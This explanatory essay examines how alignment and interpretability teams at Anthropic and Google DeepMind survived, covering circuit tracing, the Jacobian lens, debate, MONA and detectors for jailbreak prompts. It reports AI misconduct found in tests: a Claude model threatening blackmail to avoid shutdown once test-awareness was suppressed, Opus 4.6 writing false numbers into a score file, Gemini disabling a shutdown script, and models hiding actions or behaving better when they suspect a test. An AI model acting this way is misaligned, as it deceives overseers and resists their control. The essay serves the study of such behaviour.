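The features that did work were impressive. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge even in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, deception or power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues warned that a model can have a feature that represents lying without itself lying. Outsiders disagreed about how much the work helped safety. In the discussion under *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, one reader thought the team had made "maybe dubious claims" about the safety benefits, but disputed the charge that the team had presented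 interpretability as solved.

### Circuit tracing

In 2025 the team began linking features into circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features does not show. Amodei gives the example "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. The team also found that Claude plans its rhymes in advance when it writes poetry. The team found a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expects there are millions. It made its tools public, and one of its researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen, discussed them on Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*.

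To show that a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's answer changes. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red". The other represented green as a web colour code, so suppressing it didn't affect this answer, but it did change the answer when they asked for that code.

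Goel and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that mattered from ten groups of similar ones. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1, with random guessing at 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions. When they also showed it which later features each candidate fed into, it scored 0.355, still closer to guessing than to perfect. It was still hard to say what a feature does six years after Olah's group published its work on image networks.

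### What the team found in 2026

Two results from 2026 put Claude's internal activity into words. For the first, the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activity into readable text. Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026) dates this result to 7 May.

The second, in July, was the Jacobian lens. For every token in Claude's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to produce that token at some later point. To build it, the researchers calculated how a small change in one layer would alter the network's final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later one:

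J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in this layer)

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averaged over a thousand prompts so that J would reflect what Claude is generally disposed to say and not the details of one text. Multiplying Claude's activity by J and then applying the network's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

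The researchers also used the lens on a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail when the test was run normally, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude was still reading the emails. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to suspecting a test, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good result had depended partly on recognising the test, which nobody could have established from its answers alone.

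The lens misses concepts that need more than one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open model, so those findings are not unique to Claude. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had a version that filtered out some of the noise. Researchers were also still using the older methods; Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, worked on sparse autoencoders in June.

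### How much has Anthropic spent on it?

No reliable public figures exist for the team's size over time or for its compute. Anthropic had about 40 employees in total when it raised $580 million in 2022. The long author lists on the team's 2023 and 2024 papers suggest a large effort, but they may include people from other teams who helped for a few weeks. In an undated job advertisement, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic called the team "fast-growing" and its work one of the company's "core research bets on AI safety". The team had no opening for a manager at the time but was hiring researchers and engineers.

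Interpretability research came to need more compute. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability* explains that early autoencoders ran on a single graphics processor, while those for commercial models had to be split across many. Other things equal, the compute needed to train an autoencoder rises in proportion to its number of features, so the largest of the three from 2024 would have needed 32 times as much as the smallest for the same number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues used some compute just to work out how best to use the rest.

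Salaries are small by comparison. The advertised base pay for the manager went up to $425,000. At that rate, a team of 100 would cost $42.5 million a year, or about 0.09 percent of the $47 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic (2026) reported in May. The company could easily afford this, which makes the team's survival less remarkable. But affordability alone doesn't explain it, because OpenAI could also have easily afforded to keep the seven people in Mission Alignment.

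In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected the $65 billion it had just raised to advance its "safety and interpretability research". This shows that the company still wanted investors to associate it with interpretability, but the statement doesn't specify how much money would go to that research.

### Amodei's reasons

Amodei's main argument for interpretability in the 2025 essay is safety. A model that has learned to deceive people may also deceive anyone who tests it by asking questions, so he wants a way to look inside it, which he compares to a brain scan. He also thinks interpretability is the most likely source of convincing evidence that AI is dangerous, if it is, and that such evidence might make a slowdown possible. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Elsewhere in the essay he is more cautious and bets that it will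 become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

He also acknowledged that the progress up to then did not directly show how to use interpretability to reduce the risks he had described.

Amodei gives the commercial argument much less space. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries where explaining decisions is especially valuable, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain theirs. But he made the remark while urging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on interpretability, and he told competitors who disliked the prospect that they should invest too. The remark reads partly as a real plan and partly as a way of goading them. It came four years after the research began, so it can't explain why Anthropic started.

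In a footnote to the essay, Amodei recommended great caution about training production models directly on what interpretability tools find, because a model might then learn to appear harmless when the tools are used on it. He wanted to keep the tools as an independent check. A commercial motive explains this less well, because a company that mainly wanted a better product would have more reason to use every signal it had.

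### Has interpretability helped Anthropic's products?

The best-known use was "Golden Gate Claude", a demonstration in which the team amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of Anthropic's models, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature influenced behaviour, and it was good publicity, but few customers would need such a model. Researchers have since used the same kind of steering to look for faults. Goel and colleagues strengthened several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, and only one of them made it attempt blackmail in a test where it normally refuses.

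Audits before release come closest to having product value. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named the team's work on whether Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested as an influence on his own group. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation". This helped explain the model's behavior, but anyone who checked the file could already see the edit. Anthropic's account doesn't mention delaying or changing the model as a result. The audits contribute to a release, but there is little evidence so far that a release has depended on them.

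Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools with customers, as one of several investors in a $50 million funding round in April 2025. Amodei again gave the responsible development of powerful AI as the reason (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Goodfire did not say how much Anthropic invested. It later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its incomplete list of investors did not include Anthropic (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Other investors evidently expect interpretability to make money, so a market may be forming. But Goodfire was less than a year old in April 2025, so it cannot have been the reason for Anthropic's decision in 2021.

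| Use | When Anthropic first described it | What had come of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that safeguards work | 2022, as a purpose of the research | part of audits before release |
| Changing a model's behaviour | 2023, as a possible benefit | Golden Gate Claude and experiments |
| Explaining decisions to customers | 2025, as a commercial plan | no product reported |
| Improving training | 2026, after the Jacobian lens | an experiment that reduced dishonesty |

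Interpretability has worked best for the use Anthropic expected nearly from the start. When it raised money in 2022, the company said it wanted tools to look inside models "to be confident that the safeguards actually work". It had no model to sell at the time, and Amodei said it was still "gradually assembling the pieces" of usable systems. The benefit to product releases followed from research that Anthropic had wanted for safety.

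Scientific success does not explain the early years well either. Amodei has said that superposition blocked progress for a while, and the attempt to design models that avoid it failed. If Anthropic had funded only research that was going well, this would have been a natural time to cut the team. It is more likely that the founders' belief in the subject kept the funding going, and that results from 2023 onwards made the decision easier to defend. But Amodei and Olah have been at Anthropic throughout, so we can't tell whether it would have kept funding the programme without them.

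Since 2025 the motives have become harder to separate. Anthropic now says its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models, after early work on mapping their mechanisms. Customers benefit if the company catches a model that fakes its results. But the models have also changed. Once a model can suspect that it is being tested, researchers need a way to tell whether it does, even if Anthropic has nothing to sell.

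## How have long-horizon alignment groups survived at Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind has kept one alignment team going through a merger, several reorganisations and a change of leadership. The team was growing quickly while OpenAI's Superalignment team fell apart. It has since shifted some of its work to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, but still does research with no evident product.

### The team and its neighbours

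The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the lab's main group working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described the team as having two halves. AGI Alignment studied how to supervise and understand advanced systems. Frontier Safety tested Google's models for dangerous abilities and wrote the company's rules for responding to them. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor.

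The team was part of a larger safety organisation under Dragan. A separate group there, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for the current Gemini models, which left the long-horizon researchers freer to work on later systems. Leike had described a similar division at OpenAI between practical and scalable alignment. OpenAI still disbanded Superalignment, so the division alone cannot explain why Google DeepMind's team survived.

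By July 2026 Shah was leading the team, according to Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. That month Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, described work in seven areas:

| Area | What it studies | Reported use at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | how to watch what AI agents think and do | monitors on agents that Google runs internally |
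| Deep alignment | how training shapes a model's values | changes to Gemini's training, made with the Gemini teams |
| Interpretability | what happens inside a model | detectors for misuse of Gemini |
| Frontier safety | severe risks and safeguards against them | risk reports on models such as Gemini 3 Pro |
| Alignment evaluations | whether a model would sabotage its users or developers | tests on Gemini |
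| Amplified oversight | how a weak supervisor can train a stronger system | none reported |
| Causal alignment | what behaviour reveals about a system's beliefs and goals | none reported |

### How much the team has grown

Shah and colleagues reported that the team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled in about twenty months. Shah put its size in August 2024 at between 30 and 50 people, depending on who counts as a member, which implies 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's AGI safety staff nearly halved by Daniel Kokotajlo's count, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of job.

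The team's 2026 posts show that it was hiring for several roles but give no head count or growth rate. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement dated 14 August, offered $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus shares. The advertisements are weak evidence of growth because some hires may have replaced people who had left.

Compute shortages seem to have caused less trouble than at OpenAI. In early 2025 Shah wrote that a lack of compute wasn't holding up any of the team's projects and that people were much scarcer than compute. He was recruiting researchers at the time, so he had a reason to be positive. Still, nobody from the team has publicly contradicted him the way Leike and Kahn's sources contradicted OpenAI.

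### Debate

The longest-running research with no evident product is on debate between two AI systems. Researchers hope that a lie will be harder to defend than the truth, so that a weaker judge can reward the honest side even on a question the judge could never have answered alone.

In the original theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge whose working time grows only moderately with the size of the problem can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous amount of time. But real AI systems do not play perfectly, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones.

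Suppose a debater defends a false claim with 100 steps, only one of which is faulty, and each step would take weeks to check. Its honest opponent knows the claim is false but cannot tell which step is faulty. If the rules require the opponent to pick one step to attack, a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

In the team's later method, prover-estimator debate, the honest debater gives a probability for each step instead of picking one. If it gives each of 100 steps a probability of 99 percent, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To rescue the argument, the dishonest debater must say which of those probabilities is unreasonable. Shah and Farquhar explain that it cannot, because it made the steps too obscure for anyone, including itself, to judge.

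An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, addressed a related problem, the amount of work an honest debater has to do. It let the honest debater win with a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. But "moderate" was relative to the length of the full argument that a human could check, which might be impractically long for a hard question.

The experiments went worse than the theory. Shah and colleagues had existing language models debate without training them for it, and asked weaker models to judge. They compared the judges' accuracy with what the same judges achieved in other conditions:

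- When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, theory predicted that debate would work nearly as well as giving the judge the information directly. It worked significantly worse.
- When everyone had the same information, weak judges who heard a debate did no better than weak judges who answered alone.
- Stronger debaters should have made the judges more accurate, but the evidence for this was limited.

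The debaters' arguments seemed good, so the team blamed the judges. It planned to train models to judge more like people do, then train the debaters.

The team continued despite disappointing early results, when a company looking for a quick return could reasonably have stopped. By July 2026, most of the amplified oversight group's effort was going into experiments on debate. The group had not yet published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the plan worked. Neither commercial demand nor scientific success explains well why Google DeepMind has kept funding the method, which has no product use.

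### MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a way of training AI systems that addresses a different problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit at each step for everything that follows. It can therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless but makes it easier to cheat later. MONA removes that credit and replaces it with a supervisor's opinion of the step:

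ordinary training: value of a step = its own reward + later rewards

MONA: value of a step = its own reward + the supervisor's approval

In a hypothetical example, a coding system first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. Its programs pass 60 percent of thorough tests and 100 percent of easy ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with the final score, so the system learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the supervisor scores the tests themselves, giving thorough ones 0.8 and easy ones 0.3, so the system learns to write thorough tests.

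MONA removes the reward for a plan to cheat even when nobody could have spotted the plan. If the supervisor could not tell easy tests from other tests, both kinds would get the same approval. The system would still gain nothing by making the tests easy, because the later score no longer counts towards the first step.

MONA's drawback is that the system learns only long plans whose benefits the supervisor can foresee. If an unusual first step would lead to a much better program but the supervisor does not see why, the system gets no credit for it. A commercial lab might not want that, since customers pay for systems that find solutions people would have missed. In a post on its approach to AGI safety, Google DeepMind (2025) presented this limit as an advantage because it should keep an AI's long-term planning understandable to humans. MONA may therefore be an example of the alignment tax.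 Neither of the team's 2026 posts reports that Gemini's training uses it.

### What the team says it is for

In 2024 the team was already worried that its main projects did not form a complete plan. Shah and colleagues wrote that even perfect supervision during training might not be enough, because a system could behave differently in situations training had not covered. The team set out to map the ways an AI system might become misaligned and choose its research accordingly.

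The team still recommends *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper published in April 2025, as the best statement of its overall vision. The approach includes safeguards for when training fails. One is a monitor that checks an AI system's actions and detects when it can't reliably judge whether an action is safe. Google DeepMind says the monitor should then reject the action or pass it on for further review.

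More than a year later, Farquhar and Shah wrote that the broad approach had hardly changed. They said the team studies more severe harms, from more advanced AI, than the rest of the lab does. The team's mandate has therefore been more stable than that of any OpenAI team.

Its daily work has changed more. The team used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. By July 2026 it was focusing more on getting its methods into production, and Shah and Farquhar described it as "fully in the midgame". They think current models are now similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research that progress on aligning them should carry over. They also want to be prepared in case near-future Gemini models do that research themselves.

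In the team's recruitment post from the same month, however, the same two people tell applicants that much of the work on current AI systems will not carry over to the dangerous ones. The two statements are compatible if the team has in mind systems only slightly ahead of today's. A footnote to the post supports this reading, since it gives the usual target as roughly human-level AI, not superintelligence. But the difference also suggests that the team has not fully decided how far to shift its work towards Gemini.

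The team mostly runs tests that customers would never ask for. In its "honeypot" tests, for example, researchers take a real situation from a model's use and give the model an opportunity for sabotage that only a misaligned model would be likely to take. Farquhar and Shah do not expect these tests to matter much for current systems. They also admit that their focus on the future probably made the team late to useful work on present models. If the team had changed direction mainly to please product managers, it would probably have started with that work.

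The best label for the whole team is sustained, with some of its work redirected. The interpretability group changed its strategy the most.

### Publication

The team publishes a good deal, including results that are unflattering to Google. It reported that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, apparently because it treated the test as an exercise in strategy. But most of the team's work on safeguards for Google's products stays unpublished, as do the recent debate experiments. Keeping the safeguards work secret has an obvious security benefit. It is less clear why the debate work is unpublished. Shah and Farquhar say only that it has not come out yet, and it may be unfinished.

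### Mergers, moves and departures

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind, which had tried and failed to gain independence from the company, with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that the merger would speed up progress in AI, and a vice president of product joined his leadership team (Google DeepMind, 2023). The alignment team grew by 39 percent that year, even though these changes might have displaced research with no product to sell.

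In 2024 Google moved other safety staff, the Responsible AI teams in its research division, to Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google's *Building for our AI future*). In August 2026 news came that about 90 people in the lab's AI Responsibility team would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. They test Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and study the psychological effects of chatbots. The Russian news article *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that several of them feared losing their independence and their access to the model developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access, compute and staff numbers, and that the company would still support outside publication.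 Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products.

The article does not mention Shah's team, which has a different leader and remit. If his team stayed in the lab, Google moved testers of current models further from the developers and left the long-horizon researchers where they were. The simplest version of the commercial-demand explanation predicts the opposite.

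The lab's leadership changed that month too. Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations from him without the title of chief executive and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Three engineers told Fortune that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. The company was under pressure because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)). In June it had also lost two famous researchers, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, who went to Anthropic (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)). Neither worked on alignment, so their departures are weak evidence about Shah's team. The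 team's advertisement for engineers appeared nine days after the leadership change, though managers had probably approved the job earlier.

### Why has the team lasted?

Google's wealth is the most obvious explanation. Most of its income comes from advertising and other established businesses, so it does not need each new model to pay for the next. OpenAI has depended much more on ChatGPT and new investors. The alignment team is also cheap by Google's standards. At the top advertised salary, 100 people would cost $25.3 million a year, about 0.01 percent of the $205 billion that Google planned to spend in 2026, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). That excludes compute, which may cost more than the salaries.

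But, as with Anthropic's interpretability team, being able to afford the work does not explain the decision to fund it. Google's money better explains why the team did not have to fight for compute.

The founders' interest in AGI safety partly explains the groups' survival. Shah has argued that a wish to look responsible cannot explain how the work began, because DeepMind's founders cared about AGI safety in 2010, when such an interest could damage a researcher's reputation. Legg was still the team's sponsor in 2024 and led the company's AGI Safety Council in 2025. Superalignment also had a founder's support, but Sutskever lost his power within months, while Legg and Hassabis stayed.

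The team's usefulness to Gemini explains its survival better in recent years than in the early ones. Even in 2024 it did some work for releases, testing Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities and leading the writing of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This work may have won the team allies across the company, and may have protected debate and causal research by keeping them in the same team as work that Google needed. Superalignment had no such work. However, the DeepMind team nearly doubled in size before it made Gemini a priority, and two of its three main projects at the time, amplified oversight and interpretability, had little to do with a release.

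Small size is the weakest explanation for the groups' survival. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, which was far smaller, and a team that survived by going unnoticed would not have nearly doubled in size. Modest demands for compute may have mattered more. The 2024 debate experiments used existing models without new training, whereas Superalignment's plan depended on a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

The groups most likely survived because the founders wanted the research and Google's other income meant they didn't have to justify it by sales. Research on debate has lasted for years without a product, which is evidence against the commercial-demand explanation, though weaker evidence than it would be at a company that depended on income from its AI models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI treated research on supervising stronger systems in opposite ways, but they faced different commercial pressures,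 so comparing them cannot separate the effect of leadership from the effect of money.

The change of leadership may help show whether Google's wealth or Hassabis's protection did more to sustain the alignment team's unsold research. Google is still rich, but Hassabis no longer runs the lab day to day, and a CNBC commentator quoted by The Week saw the change as a turn towards making money from AI. If the team keeps that research under Kavukcuoglu, Google's wealth will look more important. If debate and causal alignment research shrinks while the work for Gemini grows, Hassabis's protection probably mattered more, and product value will have started to matter as well.

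## Why did interpretability teams turn towards near-term uses?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course in 2025, and Anthropic's in 2026. Both teams had hoped to work out completely how a neural network produces its answers. They now spend more of their time on problems that safety researchers already have, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. DeepMind gave up its old methods because the results were disappointing, and both teams took up much of their new work because models had become more capable. Commercial pressure mattered less, because neither team chose the work that would be easiest to sell.

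### What each team dropped, kept and began

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced the first change on 1 December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now look for problems that someone has to solve before AGI arrives, choose those that suit their skills, and measure progress on a "proxy task", a test on today's models that resembles the future problem. For example, to prepare for AI systems with hidden goals, researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues to find out what it is. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to drop any idea that shows no promise after two weeks.

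Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, but over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or cut back | complete reverse-engineering as the goal; research on improving sparse autoencoders | full understanding of networks as the main focus |
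| Kept | sparse autoencoders as a tool; exploratory research with a time limit | basic science of how models think and generalize |
| Began or expanded | studies of real misbehaviour, of reasoning models and of what extra training changes | monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model does not write down; tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour |
| When the work should pay off | within about 10 years, with extra weight on the next 2 to 5 | immediately or within 6 to 18 months |

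Both teams were redirected, by the definitions used for the other programmes. The changes were more gradual than their announcements, since both posts describe a shift that had taken about a year.

Anthropic also continued to publish research on methods. Its Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, produced the 2026 work on sparse autoencoders by Der, Kamath and Thompson and the improved Jacobian lens from Ayonrinde and Lindsey. Fellows may be doing more of this research while permanent staff turn to applications, but two projects are too few to establish that.

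### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people may be able to recognise. The team judged the autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild the activity from only a few features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much a better score mattered. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

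The team then tried the method on a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users who wanted something harmful from a chatbot, even when they disguised the request. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and compared two kinds of detector. The simpler kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results:

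score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

The probe flags the prompt if the score is high enough. The other kind makes the same calculation using the strengths of a few autoencoder features instead of the raw numbers.

Smith and colleagues expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses every number can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. A detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less prone to this.

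Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and kept 3,850 others for the harder test. The training examples included four "jailbreaks", texts designed to make a model comply with a forbidden request, and the harder test used two different ones. They also put alarming text inside harmless tasks. In training, a user might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while in the harder test the user might ask for the request to be rewritten in capital letters. A detector that only reacted to alarming words would wrongly flag these tasks.

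The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fit them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder seemed to be losing information that the task needed. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, the probe also did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. A reconstruction can be close to the original overall and still lose this information. Suppose, as an invented example, that the activity is (2, 1, 0.5) and only the third number indicates harmful intent. An autoencoder that rebuilds it as (2, 1, 0) has a squared error of 0.25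 out of a total of 5.25, or about 5 percent, but its reconstruction no longer contains any sign of harmful intent.

The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe because the researchers had used autoencoder features to clean the data. They found from these features that the harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, and they removed the differences. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the formatting instead of the intent. Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also gave weight to other researchers' failures to beat simple methods with autoencoders when steering models or making them forget things.

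Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting poor data, which had seemed to be a strength of autoencoders. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that early results had repeatedly looked promising until they found a stronger method to compare against. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the alternatives. The study is not independent confirmation, because three of its five authors also signed DeepMind's announcement.

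*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9 percent of those features. Real networks may differ from artificial data, and the study came out too late to influence DeepMind's decision, but it suggests that the team there had not simply been unlucky in its choice of task.

DeepMind's team found that sparse autoencoders were good at finding things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as a feature that shows whether a model knows any facts about a named person. But they worked less well than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they wanted to find. The team stopped trying to improve them and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

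### Two investigations with simple methods

DeepMind's main example of the new approach was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in those tests had fallen to zero. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity that stood for suspecting a test, and subtracted it:

direction = activity on "you are in a test" − activity on "you are talking to a real user"

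adjusted activity = original activity − (strength × direction)

With this adjustment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a more complicated method, did no better. Google DeepMind concluded that researchers can do something important with a very incomplete understanding of a model. The example also shows that Anthropic's team was doing near-term work more than a year before it announced new priorities.

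DeepMind's own example used an even simpler method. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the network, and found that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

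### Anthropic's reasons

The shutdown investigation depended on written reasoning that revealed what the model was doing. Lindsey expects such reasoning to become a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Pachocki had expressed the same worry about OpenAI's models in general. If models write out less of their thinking, safety teams will need tools that read their internal activity.

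DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams changed direction for different reasons. DeepMind's team tells researchers to try the simplest method first, which often means reading what the model wrote. Anthropic's team is developing methods that examine the model's internals, partly because it expects reading the model's text to fail. If it does, some interpretability tools that now perform worse than simple methods could become the best available.

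Lindsey's other reasons concern misbehaviour and training. Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking", or what in the situation led it to act. Anthropic's team has worked on several such cases, including one from a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers also want to predict what training will do to a model. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations.

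Anthropic's natural language autoencoders fit the new priorities well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to rebuild that activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important scores badly. Training doesn't require the description to be true or readable, but the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

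Kantamneni had been first author of the critical study of sparse autoencoders a year earlier. His new method still reconstructs a network's activity, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested it on a practical task in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents using the new method did better than those using the comparison methods.

### The case for full understanding

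Nanda used to share the more ambitious goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, disagreed in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gave his own opinion rather than OpenAI's. He wanted researchers to keep trying to understand networks completely, and pointed to circuits, including those in his own sparse models, that were becoming simpler and more faithful to what the network does. He argued that knowing a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

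Gao's argument is strongest where behaviour is ambiguous. In the shutdown case, a clearer instruction was enough to distinguish confusion from self-preservation. But a model that was deliberately hiding its aims might respond to that instruction just as a confused one would, and a description of its mechanism could then tell the two apart.

Nobody knows whether such a description is possible for a frontier model. A reader who replied under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought that full human understanding was unattainable, because models absorb much of the detail of the world and no person could hold all of it. Google DeepMind listed more technical obstacles:

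- Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the part did.
- Modern models reason at length and use outside tools, which makes the process to be explained much more complicated.
- Models built to be easier to understand, like Gao's, show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

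The team called ambitious research one bet among several and did not say it should stop. It wanted to judge this research the same way as other research, by what it helps people do.

Critics think this way of judging is the problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra burdens that competing methods do not, so the methods that remain in use are those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. The post criticizes natural language autoencoders because researchers cannot trace which part of the activity led to a description, and because the model that writes the description can make things up. Made-up descriptions are a serious problem for a monitoring tool, and checking its findings by other methods only partly solves it.

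A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to planning for results within ten years. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have found less if they had considered only plans that promised quick results. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right about the history of science, but that history is no guide to how long interpretability researchers have. Someone who expects AGI in three years has reason to prefer a modest tool now to a theory that would take ten years.

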